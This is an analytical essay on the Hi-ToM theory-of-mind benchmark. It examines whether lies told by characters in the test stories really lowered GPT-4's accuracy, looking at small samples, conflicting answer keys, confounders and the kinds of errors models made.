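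GPT-4's scores in stories without lies would help show which reasoning steps the lies affected. If lies affected only the first-order step, each drop would be proportional to the score without lies. GPT-4's joint accuracy without lies would then have to be 57% as high at second order as at first, 50% as high at third and 34% as high at fourth. If the higher-order scores were lower than that, lies must have harmed the later steps too. He et al. plot the scores without lies but give only the drops in their text.

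## Are the sample and the answer key good enough to trust the curve?

The fall that He and colleagues reported could have a cause other than GPT-4's reasoning. The stories with four lies may have happened to be hard, or their official answers may be wrong. In October 2026, You and colleagues published an audit of the released Hi-ToM data that bears on both possibilities.

### How many stories are behind each point?

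According to He and colleagues, the characters communicate in half of the 120 stories, or 60, but You and colleagues found only 45 such stories.

The 2023 scores fit the original description. GPT-3.5-turbo's 26.33% on stories with deception equals 79 right answers out of 300, the number of questions in 60 stories with five questions each. Forty-five stories would have 225 questions, and no whole number of right answers out of 225 gives 26.33%. So He and colleagues apparently counted as deceptive 15 stories in which You and colleagues found no claim. Perhaps the later team counted only claims about the object in the question, and the characters in those 15 stories lie only about other objects. Or the released stories may differ slightly from the ones GPT-4 read.

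Neither team reports how many stories have one, two, three or four lies, and the released data don't include those counts, so the size of each group is a guess. An even split of the 45 stories would put about 11 in each group, or 15 if the correct total is 60. The 2023 paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for the drops in accuracy.

Eleven is a very small number. Suppose GPT-4's true accuracy on a certain kind of story is 60%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true accuracy, is then

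√(0.6 × 0.4 / 11) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

With 11 stories, each answer changes the measured accuracy by about 9 percentage points. If GPT-4 got 7 of the 11 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. With 15 stories, the standard error is still about 13 percentage points.

The four-lie group may well be smaller than that, because one-chapter stories can't have more than two lies. If only five stories had four lies, the standard error would be about 22 points. Pooling the answers from both prompts would help a little, but two answers about the same story aren't independent, so a group of 11 stories would still have a standard error of at least 10 points.

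The invented starting scores from the earlier example (95%, 65%, 40% and 25%) can show how this affects the four drops, assuming 75 stories that contain no lies and 11 that contain four lies. A negative drop means that lies improved accuracy.

| Order | Reported drop (points) | Standard error of the drop (points) | Rough 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 15 | 3 to 61 |
| Second | 18.1 | 16 | −13 to 50 |
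| Third | 16 | 14 | −12 to 44 |
| Fourth | 11 | 12 | −12 to 34 |

Only the range for the first-order drop excludes zero. This method is crude for such small groups, and an exact test supports the first-order result more strongly. If GPT-4 got 71 of 75 stories right without lies and 7 of 11 right with four lies, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. So the first-order drop is probably not due to chance, but its true size could be 10 points or 50. Each of the other three drops could easily be due to chance.

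All four scores drop, but the drops are not independent, because they come from the same stories and joint accuracy counts a first-order mistake against every higher order. A few unusually hard stories in the four-lie group would lower all four scores at once.

The shape of the curve is even less certain than its overall fall. If first-order accuracy fell steadily by 32 points over four lies, each lie would lower it by 8 points, which is less than the effect of one story in a group of 11. The data can't show whether the first lie causes most of the drop or the drop is spread across all four. Detecting an 8-point difference between neighboring lie counts would take roughly 300 stories at each count. With five counts and five questions per story, that comes to 7,500 prompts, about six times as many as each model received in 2023. The script could generate that many stories. He and colleagues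 say they tested only four models because of limited computing resources and budget, and the same limits may explain the small sample.

The simpler comparison, between all the stories with deception and all the stories without it, has 300 answers in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points if the answers are independent and could reach 9 if the five answers about a story tend to be right or wrong together. GPT-4's gap of 4.61 points without reasoning steps could therefore be noise, and its gap of 8.32 points with reasoning steps is borderline significant at best.

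### Two official answers to one question

The plain and chain-of-thought copies of a question have the same story, so they should have the same official answer. None of the 138 conflicts that You and colleagues found are at zeroth or first order, and their number rises from there:

| Order | Conflicting answers (of 120 questions) | Stories with a conflict at this order or a lower one | Highest score if both copies get the same response |
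|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| First | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Second | 35 | 29% | 85.4% |
| Third | 48 | 40–69% | 80.0% |
| Fourth | 55 | 46–100% | 77.1% |

Ambiguity in the rules about lies may explain some of the conflicts, but it can't explain all of them. In the pear story, seven of the 20 possible second-order questions had two defensible answers, while every first-order question had one. But there are 55 conflicts at fourth order and only 45 stories with claims, so at least ten conflicts must be in stories where, by the same team's count, nobody makes a claim.

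A programming error would fit the pattern better. If one version of the script updated the tables of nested beliefs wrongly and a later version fixed this, the two versions would agree on simple questions and disagree more often on longer ones. The manual check by He and colleagues didn't catch the conflicts.

The 32-point drop in first-order joint accuracy is the one drop on the curve that the disputed answers can't have affected, because that measure uses only the zeroth- and first-order answers, and all of those agree.

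Errors in the answer key could affect the third- and fourth-order drops most. GPT-4 gets credit at fourth order only if all five of its answers match the official ones, so one wrong official answer at second, third or fourth order makes the score for that story unreliable. About 46% of the stories have at least one conflict if the conflicts at different orders mostly fall in the same stories, and every story has one if they are spread as widely as possible. The ranges in the table come from these two extremes.

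Errors in the answer key could make a drop in accuracy look larger or smaller than it is. If the key were wrong for 20% of the stories without lies and 50% of the stories with four lies, a model that never makes a mistake would lose 30 points of measured accuracy, even though lies have no effect on it. If the key were instead wrong for 40% of the stories in both groups, and lies lowered another model's true accuracy from 60% to 40%, its measured accuracy would fall from 36% to 24%, ignoring wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key. A real drop of 20 points would then look like 12. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether the conflicts are concentrated in the stories with lies, but the published audit breaks them down only by order.

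### The highest possible score

The conflicts also limit the score of any model that answers both copies of a question alike. Of the 600 questions, 462 have the same official answer in both copies, so such a model can get all 924 of those prompts right. On each of the other 138 questions, it can match only one of the two official answers. Its maximum score is therefore 924 + 138 = 1,062 of the 1,200 prompts, or 88.5%.

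A model can beat this limit only if it changes its answer between the two copies and happens to do so in the right direction. The limit may also be too high, because it assumes that one of the two conflicting answers is always correct. If both are wrong for some questions, a solver that reasons perfectly will score lower.

These problems don't fully explain GPT-4's low scores. It scored 58% to 60% overall in 2023, far below 88.5%. At fourth order, its standard accuracy was a little over 20% in the results that He and colleagues describe, when about 77% was possible. GPT-4 was bad at the long questions, even if the answer key is too unreliable to show how much lies lowered its accuracy.

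### When both copies agree

The two copies of the first-order answers agree throughout, but this doesn't prove they are right. If the same code produced both copies, any mistake it made would appear in both.

ToMi, the older question set, shows how this can happen. It came out in 2019 with a single official answer to each question, so there were no second copies to compare. In *Textual Time Travel*, Arodi and Cheung (2021) noticed a problem with the official answers while examining the questions their program had failed. In one story, Liam, Chloe and Hunter are in a bedroom with a pineapple in the green cupboard. Liam leaves, then Hunter moves the pineapple to the blue pantry. The question is where Liam thinks Hunter will look for it. The correct answer is the green cupboard, because Liam doesn't know about the move, but the official answer was the blue pantry.

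They traced the fault to the script's belief tracking, which failed to update beliefs when a character left before the object moved and when a character entered a different room. In their second example, Noah leaves a pantry, Aria moves a melon within it, and Noah then walks into the kitchen. According to ToMi's answer key, Noah expects Aria to look in the melon's new location, as if he had returned to the pantry and seen it there.

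In both examples the official answer is the object's real location, so correct reasoning about beliefs would have been marked wrong. A program that ignored beliefs and always named the real location would have got credit for these questions.

The fault affected a large share of the second-order questions. You et al. used their own program to work out the answers to 1,998 of them. Their answers matched the key on all 550 questions marked as involving a false belief, but on only 68.0% of the 1,448 marked as involving a true one. The remaining mismatches number about 463, or 23% of the total. If these are all false beliefs that the script marked as true, the real number of false-belief questions is about 1,013, or 51%. This is close to the 52% in the test set that Arodi and Cheung generated with the corrected script.

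Researchers soon repaired ToMi. Arodi and Cheung generated a new set of 1,000 stories, and Sclar and colleagues released another corrected version. *Think Twice* (2023), which tests a method for improving models' answers about beliefs, also uses relabeled second-order questions. Hi-ToM is harder to repair from the released answers alone, because when copies conflict, there is no way to tell which one to keep. A 2026 study by You and colleagues still used the released answers to score models, although its measurements of effective order (the number of distinct story events needed to settle the successive beliefs in a question) don't depend on those answers.

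There is some indirect evidence that most of the undisputed Hi-ToM answers follow a consistent set of rules. The method that You and colleagues propose scores as high as 87.6%. If it gives the same responses to both copies of Hi-ToM, it must have missed very few of the answers on which the copies agree.

The script's rule for characters who were never in the room is consistent, but the prompt leaves it out. A careful reader of the prompt can therefore disagree with the official answer to a first-order question even when both copies of the question have the same official answer. This can happen only in stories where the characters talk, so it could account for part of the 32-point drop. Researchers could easily check Hi-ToM's first-order answers against people's, as Sclar and colleagues did for ToMi.

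## Was it the lying that lowered accuracy, or something that came with it?

GPT-4 probably got worse at first-order questions when the stories contained four lies. But those stories differ from the stories without lies in other ways. They have at least two chapters, and their characters talk to one another, which nobody does in the stories without lies. Some of what the characters say is about objects that aren't in the questions. Their conversations also change who knows what, which can make a question harder even if everyone tells the truth.

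The 2023 results can't separate these causes. Later evidence mostly supports the last one, at least for the questions with two or more nested beliefs.

### Longer stories

Stories with more lies also tend to be longer, because a story with four lies needs two or three chapters, while a story with none may have only one. The characters' conversations add length too. In the carrot story, three of the 18 lines are there only because the characters go to a waiting room and make two remarks.

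He and colleagues contradict themselves about how story length affects accuracy. In their main text, accuracy falls as stories get shorter, but in their appendix, it falls as stories get longer. The appendix is almost certainly right, because they also found that models often overlook moves and conversations in three-chapter stories. Even so, the average prompt was about 453 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), far below GPT-4-32k's limit of about 32,000.

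Length alone probably can't explain a 32-point fall, but it could explain a smaller one. Suppose the stories without lies are split evenly among the three lengths, every story with four lies has three chapters, and GPT-4 made no first-order mistakes in the shorter stories without lies. For length alone to produce the fall, GPT-4's joint accuracy on three-chapter stories without lies would have to be 52%. The average without lies would then be (100 + 100 + 52) / 3 = 84%, which is 32 points higher. A drop from 100% to 52% because of one more chapter is hard to believe. But there were so few stories that the true fall could be as small as 10 points, and length alone would produce that if accuracy on the three-chapter stories were 85%, which is quite plausible.

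He and colleagues also plotted joint accuracy separately for each story length and report lower scores on the stories with deception. This comparison is fairer than the curve from zero lies to four, which they did not break down by length. Anyone can repeat the comparison by length with a new model, because the fields defined in Hugging Face's *Upload Hi-ToM.py* include each story's length and whether it has deception.

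The number of lines in a story is a poor guide to its difficulty. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) measures a problem's complexity by how many states a reader has to track to answer it. Across five benchmarks, the error rates of four models, including GPT-4, rose strongly with this measure. Objects that a model did not need to track had only a partial influence. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which presents another story generator, explains how adding people to a story can raise average accuracy. When the number of events is fixed, some of the extra people barely take part, and questions about them are easy.

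By this reasoning, a second chapter about a melon should only modestly reduce accuracy on a question about a pear. Length probably explains some of the drop in accuracy on the curve, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Talk without lies

Hi-ToM compares stories in which characters lie with stories in which they say nothing. Apart from the few remarks that the script makes true, it has no honest conversation to compare with the lies. *Decompose-ToM* (2025), which tests a method for breaking such problems into smaller ones, calls the two halves of the benchmark "Tell" and "no-Tell". Those names are better than "with deception" and "without deception", because the halves differ in whether characters talk. However, the paper reports only averages over both halves.

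An honest remark would require much of the same tracking as a lie. If Isabella truthfully tells Charlotte where the pear is, the reader still has to note who heard her, check who left the room later, and remember that Emma doesn't know about the conversation. In a story where the characters don't talk, the reader doesn't have to decide whom to trust.

Models can also make mistakes when characters are honest. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story in which nobody lies, about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Before Sam sees the bag, a friend tells her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. GPT-3.5 was told that Sam believes her friend, but it still answered incorrectly, as though Sam had stopped believing the friend or forgotten what she had heard. This result comes from one short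 story and an old model.

Hagendorff's short tasks give some evidence that spoken falsehoods are not consistently harder for models than other kinds of deception. In some tasks someone recommends the wrong room, and in others someone sticks the wrong label on a box. GPT-4 had little trouble with either kind. It scored 99% on speech and 97.5% on labels, and 95% and 99% when a third party had warned the victim. ChatGPT did much better on speech than on labels without the warning (99% against 83%) but worse with it (86% against 94%).

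Two studies from 2026 suggest that models find it harder to track who knows what than to recognize deception. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every belief in a story and then label each one in seven ways. One label records whether the belief is private, shared or public, and another records whether it arises in a deceptive context. The best model got the deception label right for 86% of the beliefs. Models had trouble with the label for who has access to the information, which matters just as much when people are honest. But the 86% is weak evidence that deception is easy, because if most beliefs in the stories have nothing to do with deception, a model could miss most of the deceptive ones and still do well on that label.

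The other study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), examined how the internal components of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, handle false beliefs. It found a group of attention heads (components that move information between words) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, even if the representation isn't in anyone's mind. The researchers also used false photographs, which show a scene as it was before something changed. If models process a lied-to character in the same way, they need no special mechanism for lies, which are one more way for a belief to differ from the facts. The researchers leave open whether other parts of the model deal only with beliefs.

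### Lies about something else

Some lies, like Emma's remark about the radish, can't change an answer about the object in the question. The released script would produce many of them, because a later chapter returns to that object only one time in six.

In a two-chapter story with four lies, two in each chapter, the expected number of relevant lies, meaning lies about the object in the question, is 2 + 2 × 1/6, or about 2.3. In five out of six of these stories, the number is exactly two, so going from two lies to four usually adds no relevant ones. If only relevant lies lower GPT-4's accuracy, it should fall over the first two lies and then mostly level off, whereas if any lie is a distraction, it should keep falling. The published curve is based on perhaps a dozen stories at each count, which is too few to tell which pattern holds.

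The stories without lies also contain irrelevant sentences, such as the one about Noah seeing a monkey, but that sentence doesn't suggest a location for the carrot. "The radish is in the red suitcase" has the same form as the sentences that matter, and it names a container that could be among the answer choices. A model that loses track of which object is which might well answer "red suitcase", which would be a real failure but unrelated to understanding deception.

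Irrelevant lies may noticeably affect the results on this benchmark. You and colleagues found claims in only 45 of the 60 stories with talk. If that is because the talk in the other 15 is all about other objects, then a quarter of the stories with deception contain no lie that could affect any answer. Including them would make the average gap between the two halves smaller than the effect of a relevant lie.

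### Harder questions

A question can require less reasoning than the number of names in it suggests, as with the cake that everyone watches being moved. You et al. measure how much reasoning a question actually requires with what they call effective order.

Suppose a question names *k* characters, q₁ to qₖ, starting with the outermost one. Stopping after each name gives a series of shorter questions: what q₁ thinks, what q₁ thinks q₂ thinks, and so on up to the full question. Let sⱼ be the latest event in the story that settles the question ending at the *j*th name. The effective order is the number of different events among these:

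r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

*r* can't be larger than *k*. When they are equal, the question has full effective order, and each layer of belief depends on a separate event.

The pear story shows how a remark can change r. This version drops the two original remarks and has Isabella speak instead. She was the last to leave, so she knows the pear is in the red treasure chest, and the others will believe her. The question is where Charlotte thinks Emma thinks the pear is.

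| Isabella's remark | Where Charlotte thinks it is | Where Charlotte thinks Emma thinks it is | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | blue suitcase | blue suitcase | 1 |
| Private lie to Charlotte | blue drawer | blue suitcase | 2 |
| Private truth to Charlotte | red chest | blue suitcase | 2 |
| Public lie | blue drawer | blue drawer | 1 |
| Public truth | red chest | red chest | 1 |

Without a remark, Emma's move to the suitcase determines both what Charlotte believes and what she thinks Emma believes. After a private remark, Charlotte believes what Isabella told her, but she still bases her view of Emma's belief on the move they both saw. A reader who is asked what Charlotte thinks Emma believes, and answers with Charlotte's own belief, is right in the first row and wrong in the next two.

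The truth of the remark does not affect r. In You and colleagues' formula, an event passes on a value that "need not be correct", and only who receives it matters. A public remark can make things simpler by giving everyone the same belief at once. Its truth still matters in another way, because a reader who ignores beliefs and names the pear's real location also answers correctly after the public truth, but not after the public lie.

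You and colleagues used the generator's record of events to calculate r for every belief question in Hi-ToM. They also counted how often the correct answer matches the object's real location or the answer to one of the shorter questions.

| Order of question | Claims in the story? | Average effective order | Full effective order | Answer matches a simpler one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | no | 1.29 | 29.3% | 73.3% |
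| Second | yes | 1.58 | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Third | no | 1.47 | 2.7% | 86.7% |
| Third | yes | 2.02 | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Fourth | no | 1.84 | 0.0% | 89.3% |
| Fourth | yes | 2.44 | 6.7% | 77.8% |

Questions in stories with claims are harder by both measures. At fourth order, a single event is enough to answer 24 of the 75 questions in stories without claims, but only 2 of the 45 in stories with them. In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* still described deceptive claims as making Hi-ToM's higher-order questions "particularly challenging". The audit supports this, but it also provides a reason for the difficulty that doesn't depend on deception.

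People find such questions harder too. You et al. gave twenty adults three stories from their benchmark, HopToM, whose main questions are designed to have full effective order. At second order, participants answered 32% of the main questions correctly, compared with 77% of control questions that had the same number of nested beliefs but an easier structure. At fourth order, the figures were 7% and 42%. Participants could not reread the stories, so some of their errors were probably failures of memory.

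The missing shortcuts could explain roughly 4.9 points of GPT-4's accuracy loss on Hi-ToM. This estimate uses results from HopToM, where two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, scored 64% and 56% on nested questions when a simpler answer was also correct and about 10% when it wasn't, a difference of about 50 points. GPT-4 also tended to give simpler answers, so the estimate assumes that shortcuts helped it by the same amount on Hi-ToM. The share of Hi-ToM questions with a shortcut is lower in stories with claims by 17.8 points at second order, 20 at third and 11.6 at fourth. With a 50-point advantage per shortcut, the expected accuracy losses are half those differences, or 8.9, 10 and 5.8 points. The average over all five orders, with no loss at the lowest two, is 4.9 points.

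GPT-4's reported loss was 4.61 points when it answered directly and 8.32 when it wrote out its reasoning. The match with the first number is partly luck, since the 50-point advantage comes from different models and stories, and the HopToM analysis defines a simpler answer slightly more broadly. Still, the loss of shortcuts could account for the whole gap in the first case and a little over half of it in the second.

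Effective order doesn't explain the 32-point fall on first-order questions as easily, because these questions have only one layer and so always have an effective order of 1, with or without lies. But a lie can still remove a shortcut. If nobody moves the pear after Charlotte leaves, she is right about where it is until someone lies to her, and until then a model can answer correctly by just naming the real location. This shortcut works for half of the first-order questions across Hi-ToM. You et al. don't report the figure separately for stories with and without claims, so it's unclear how much of the first-order fall the shortcut explains.

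### Does this explain the effect away?

The answer depends on what "the effect of lying" means. Story length is a straightforward confounder, an outside factor that varies along with the lies. A researcher can make a story longer without adding a lie, or add a lie and cut a line elsewhere. Question structure differs from length because the lies themselves change it. For example, Charlotte and Emma disagree because of Isabella's private lie. Holding the structure fixed would remove part of the lie's effect.

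If the claim is that models find stories with lies harder, then lies have this effect through the structure of the story. People who lie to one another end up with different beliefs, and a model used to follow a negotiation or a family quarrel has to keep those beliefs apart. True statements made in private would cause the same difficulty, but that doesn't help someone who needs the model to follow a conversation in which people lie.

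The structure of the stories largely explains the drop in accuracy, at least for questions above first order. The 2023 comparison doesn't show that Isabella's private lie would be harder for models to follow than a private truth. Many questions about the stories without lies can also be answered by a shortcut, so part of the drop comes from losing correct answers that models had reached without tracking anyone's beliefs.

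Lei and colleagues provide some support for this view. In their method, a claim can change characters' beliefs but not the facts of the world, and the model builds each character's view of the events in turn. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every Hi-ToM question correctly, including those about lies. Lei and colleagues must have scored one official answer per question, since no single answer can match two that conflict. These models had no remaining difficulty with falsehood once the method organized the characters' views. But the method also includes rules for how a claim changes a belief, so it removes two possible sources of difficulty at once.

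Comparing lies with honest mistakes would be a more direct test. HopToM includes both, as "deceptive communication" and "unintentional misreport", but its stories can combine several such features, and You et al. do not report a separate score for each.

### Children do better when there is a trick

Psychologists have tested how deception affects young children's answers while keeping the structure of the story nearly fixed. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies of false-belief tasks, with more than 4,000 children. In some versions of the task, a character moves some chocolate for no stated reason, and in others the character moves it to trick its owner. Children were more likely to answer correctly when there was a trick.

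Children's odds of answering correctly were 1.90 times as high when the task involved a trick. At 44 months, that means being right 66% of the time, compared with about half the time without a trick. The benefit was about the same at every age. Adjusting for age and two other features of the task raised the odds ratio slightly, to 2.10. The pooled result is useful partly because individual studies had disagreed about whether tricks help.

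One explanation is that a child who hears that someone is trying to fool Maxi has a reason to think about what Maxi believes. Other changes that shift attention from reality to belief also help. Children do better if the story states the character's belief outright, or if someone has eaten the chocolate, so there is no real location to point to. Even with all the helpful features combined, the youngest children did not reliably beat chance.

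This finding doesn't contradict the Hi-ToM result, because the two involve different kinds of deception. In the meta-analysis, "deception" means moving or swapping an object to fool someone, and nobody has to say anything false. Only the reason for the move changes, while the number of events and beliefs stays the same. In Hi-ToM, each deceptive sentence adds another event to keep track of. The children's results therefore suggest that deceptive intent doesn't by itself make a false belief harder for people to understand. Language models may differ, which a researcher could test by giving a model the same stories with and without "to trick Sally".

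### An experiment that would separate the causes

The best test would reuse the same stories and change only what the characters say. Each story has four slots, and each slot holds either a remark or a neutral sentence of about the same length, such as one about a monkey. A story can then have from zero to four remarks without changing much in length.

The remarks are also either true or false, and either about the object in the question or about another object in the story. The speaker should be someone who knows where both objects are, as Isabella would if she left last. Otherwise a remark could be sincere but false, or a lie that happens to be true. Each story has 17 versions: one with no remarks, and four for each number of remarks from one to four. Half of the stories should use private remarks and half public ones. The slots should fall at different points in the story, since GPT-4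 did better in long stories when the answer was the first or last container mentioned.

The possible causes then predict different results:

| Cause | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| Length | No fall when remarks replace neutral sentences |
| Talk | A similar fall for true and false remarks |
| Distraction | A similar fall for remarks about either object |
| Structure | A fall that shrinks when the questions compared have the same effective order and the same shortcuts |
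| Falsehood itself | A larger fall for false remarks than for true ones, even among such matched questions |

Several of these may be true at once, and the experiment would measure the size of each.

Existing tools can do most of this work. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) presents StorySim, which generates stories from a "storyboard" that fixes what each character does. You et al. likewise decide who knows what before they write the text. A program should work out the answers from that plan. The program by You et al. agreed with 98.5% of the official answers to location questions in another benchmark, and it answered all 90 questions in a HopToM set correctly when given an accurate record of the events. Two teams could write such programs independently and drop any question on which the programs disagree. The prompt would also have to state every rule the programs use, including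 what a listener assumes about how the object reached its new place. People should check a sample and be allowed to reread the story.

The number of stories depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a remark lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If each version uses different stories, the number needed per version is

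n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The first bracket reflects the significance level and the 80% chance. The second is the random variation in the two scores, which is greatest when the scores are near 50%.

Using the same stories in every version needs fewer, because some stories are easy and others hard, and this no longer adds noise to the comparison. What matters is how often the model gets one version right and the other wrong. Let *b* be the share of stories it gets right only without the remark, and *c* the share it gets right only with it. Then

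n ≈ 7.85 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

where 7.85 is the square of the first bracket, before rounding. If the remark spoils 15% of the stories and fixes 5%, accuracy still falls by 10 points, but about 150 stories are enough. If the two answers to a story were no more alike than answers to unrelated stories, *b* would be 30% and *c* 20%, and the formula would give 385 again.

With 150 stories, 17 versions of each and five questions per version, a model would have to answer 12,750 prompts. At the average length of a Hi-ToM prompt, that is about 5.8 million tokens, ten times what He and colleagues used per model in 2023.

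Detecting much smaller effects would take more stories. You et al. used McNemar's test, a paired comparison, to see whether answer choices helped GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, on 900 questions. Its accuracy was 55.4% without the choices and 58.3% with them, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. An experiment with 150 stories could detect a 10-point effect of lying but would probably miss a 3-point effect.

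## Where does the reasoning go wrong in stories with lies?

In the pear story, the pear is really in the red treasure chest. Aiden last saw it in the blue crate, but he publicly claims that it is in the blue drawer. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe him, and Isabella doesn't. Different mistakes lead to different containers, so a wrong answer is a clue to what went wrong:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Likely mistake |
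|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the pear really? | red chest | blue drawer | Taking the claim as fact |
| Where does Isabella think it is? | red chest | blue drawer | Assuming that every listener believes the claim |
| Where does Aiden think it is? | blue crate | blue drawer | Assuming that a liar believes his own lie |
| Where does Charlotte think it is? | blue drawer | red chest | Giving the real location |
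| Where does Charlotte think it is? | blue drawer | blue suitcase | Ignoring the claim |
| Where does Aiden think Charlotte thinks it is? | blue drawer | blue crate | Stopping at what Aiden thinks |

Some wrong answers have more than one possible cause. The pear started in the red chest, which is both its real location and the first container in the story, so a model that answers "red chest" for Charlotte may be choosing it for either reason. An answer of "blue drawer" for Isabella may mean that the model treated the claim as a fact about the pear, or that it got only Isabella's belief wrong. If the model correctly answers "red chest" to the zeroth-order question, which asks where the pear really is, but still answers "blue drawer" for Isabella, its mistake is about whom she trusts.

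### Did the lies mislead the models themselves?

Little seems to go wrong on the zeroth-order questions, nearly all of which GPT-4 answered correctly. With chain-of-thought prompting, the models did somewhat worse on these questions in stories with lies, but He and colleagues don't say by how much.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Hi-ToM on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning switched on and then off. The model named the object's real location correctly in both modes on 233 of the 240 zeroth-order prompts, so it failed on at most seven in each mode. Even if all seven were about the 45 stories with claims, it got at least 83 of those stories' 90 prompts right, or 92%.

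This model answered first-order questions correctly in both modes on only 135 prompts. It nearly always located the object correctly, but it made errors about which character believed what.

### Five kinds of error

He and colleagues also read 300 step-by-step responses, 150 each from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and looked for five kinds of error. Their examples all come from GPT-4:

| Kind of error | Example |
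|---|---|
| Insufficient reasoning depth | Asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 names the place where Jack last saw it |
| Commonsense error | Aiden has left the pantry but can still see what happens there |
| Hallucination | Benjamin made up a story about a cat so that nobody would notice what he was planning |
| Temporal ignorance | Lily left at step 8, which was after Amelia moved the corn at step 11 |
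| Spurious causal inference | Emma should believe Carter because he spoke to her in private |

In the last example, Carter privately tells Emma that the tomato is in the green drawer. GPT-4's output justifies trusting him on the grounds that nobody else can hear a private remark, "so Emma has no reason to doubt Carter's information." But privacy only affects who else knows about the remark. Under the exit-order rule, Emma should believe Carter only if he left the room after she did. If he did, GPT-4's conclusion is correct, but it doesn't follow from the remark being private.

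In one story, Benjamin sees a cat and never tells anyone. The prompt's warning that everyone tends to lie may have led GPT-4 to invent a plot.

A mistake about timing can cause more errors when characters lie. Suppose a model thinks that Emma left the workshop after Aiden. It will wrongly conclude that she saw him move the pear to the crate, and also that she has no reason to believe his claim. In a story without lies, only the first wrong conclusion is possible.

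Errors became more common as the order of the question rose. GPT-3.5 made many more commonsense errors, hallucinations and spurious causal inferences than GPT-4. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4 had largely overcome hallucinations and spurious causal inferences, so the mistake about Carter was probably unusual for it. It still had problems with reasoning depth, timing and common sense.

This classification can't show which errors are caused by lies, because He and colleagues don't separate the responses about stories with lies from the rest. None of the five categories covers believing a lie or misjudging a listener. The sample is also small, with about 30 responses per model at each order if they divided it evenly. Their printed prompt has the model answer before explaining, so a mistake in the explanation may not have caused the wrong answer.

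### Repeating the first-order answer

GPT-4 often gave the same answer to a first-order question and to a longer question about the same story. The correct answers matched much less often:

| Order of the longer question | GPT-4's answer matched its first-order answer (%) | Correct answer matched the first-order one (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 72.4 | 30.9 | 41.5 |
| Third | 64.6 | 20.9 | 43.7 |
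| Fourth | 59.8 | 22.2 | 37.6 |

The gap is the minimum share of cases in which GPT-4 gave the same answer to two questions with different official answers. In each of those cases, at least one of its answers was wrong. Faulty official answers can't explain the whole gap. If one of the two conflicting answers to a question is always right, the official answer is wrong for about 15% of second-order prompts and 23% of fourth-order prompts, well below the gaps.

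Each longer question adds a name to the front. If a model is asked where Emma thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is and repeats its answer about Charlotte, it has in effect ignored Emma. In the carrot example, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake by keeping the first name, Jack, and ignoring Hannah and William. Both are shallower-belief answers, meaning wrong answers that would be right for a question with fewer nested beliefs.

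The pear story wouldn't show whether a model considers only the last character named in a question. The story has 13 second-order questions with a single defensible answer, and in each one that answer is also what the last-named character really thinks. Aiden's claim is public, so everyone knows what Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin have heard.

The version in which Isabella's private lie to Charlotte is the only remark would reveal the mistake. Emma doesn't know about the lie, so she thinks Charlotte still believes the pear is in the suitcase. A model that ignores Emma answers "blue drawer", which is wrong. Without the lie, the same model would be right. (A private truth would catch it too.)

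Lies could plausibly lower GPT-4's accuracy this way without misleading it about the pear. But He and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4 repeated its answers more often in stories with lies. They suggest, but didn't test, that models simplify questions because their training text consists mostly of simple patterns.

Newer models also give simple answers, though not always the same ones. In the stories in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, the most common mistake was naming the first place the characters had been together. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made this mistake far more often than GPT-4 or DeepSeek's R1.

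### Does written reasoning carry a mistake forward?

He et al. suggest that chain-of-thought prompting can make deception more harmful. A lie may mislead the model at one step, and later steps then build on the mistake.

For example, a model might first write that Emma left after Aiden, then conclude that she saw the pear in the crate and doesn't believe his claim. If asked where Isabella thinks Emma thinks the pear is, it would answer "blue crate", because Isabella also saw Aiden put the pear there and knows who left when. This answer is wrong, even though each step follows from the one before.

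If this happens often, chain-of-thought prompting should help less in stories with lies. For three of the four models it did:

| Model | Change in accuracy without deception (points) | Change with deception (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | +3.60 | −0.09 | −3.69 |
| Claude-instant | +3.00 | −1.67 | −4.67 |
| Guanaco 65B | +1.67 | −6.34 | −8.01 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +7.00 | +9.00 | +2.00 |

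GPT-3.5 is a clear exception, since written reasoning helped it slightly more when the characters lied.

The differences are also small for the amount of data. If a fifth of a model's answers switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, the standard error of each difference in the last column is about 3.7 points, even if all the answers are independent. Only Guanaco's difference is more than twice that, and Guanaco's reported scores are inconsistent with each other.

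The answer key is also a problem because 138 questions have conflicting official answers in the plain and chain-of-thought copies. A model that gave identical responses to both copies could therefore score up to 23 points higher on one of them, a much larger difference than any change in the table.

The most serious objection to He et al.'s idea is that the model is prompted to give its answer before its explanation, so the idea could apply only to responses in which the model did not follow this instruction and reasoned first.

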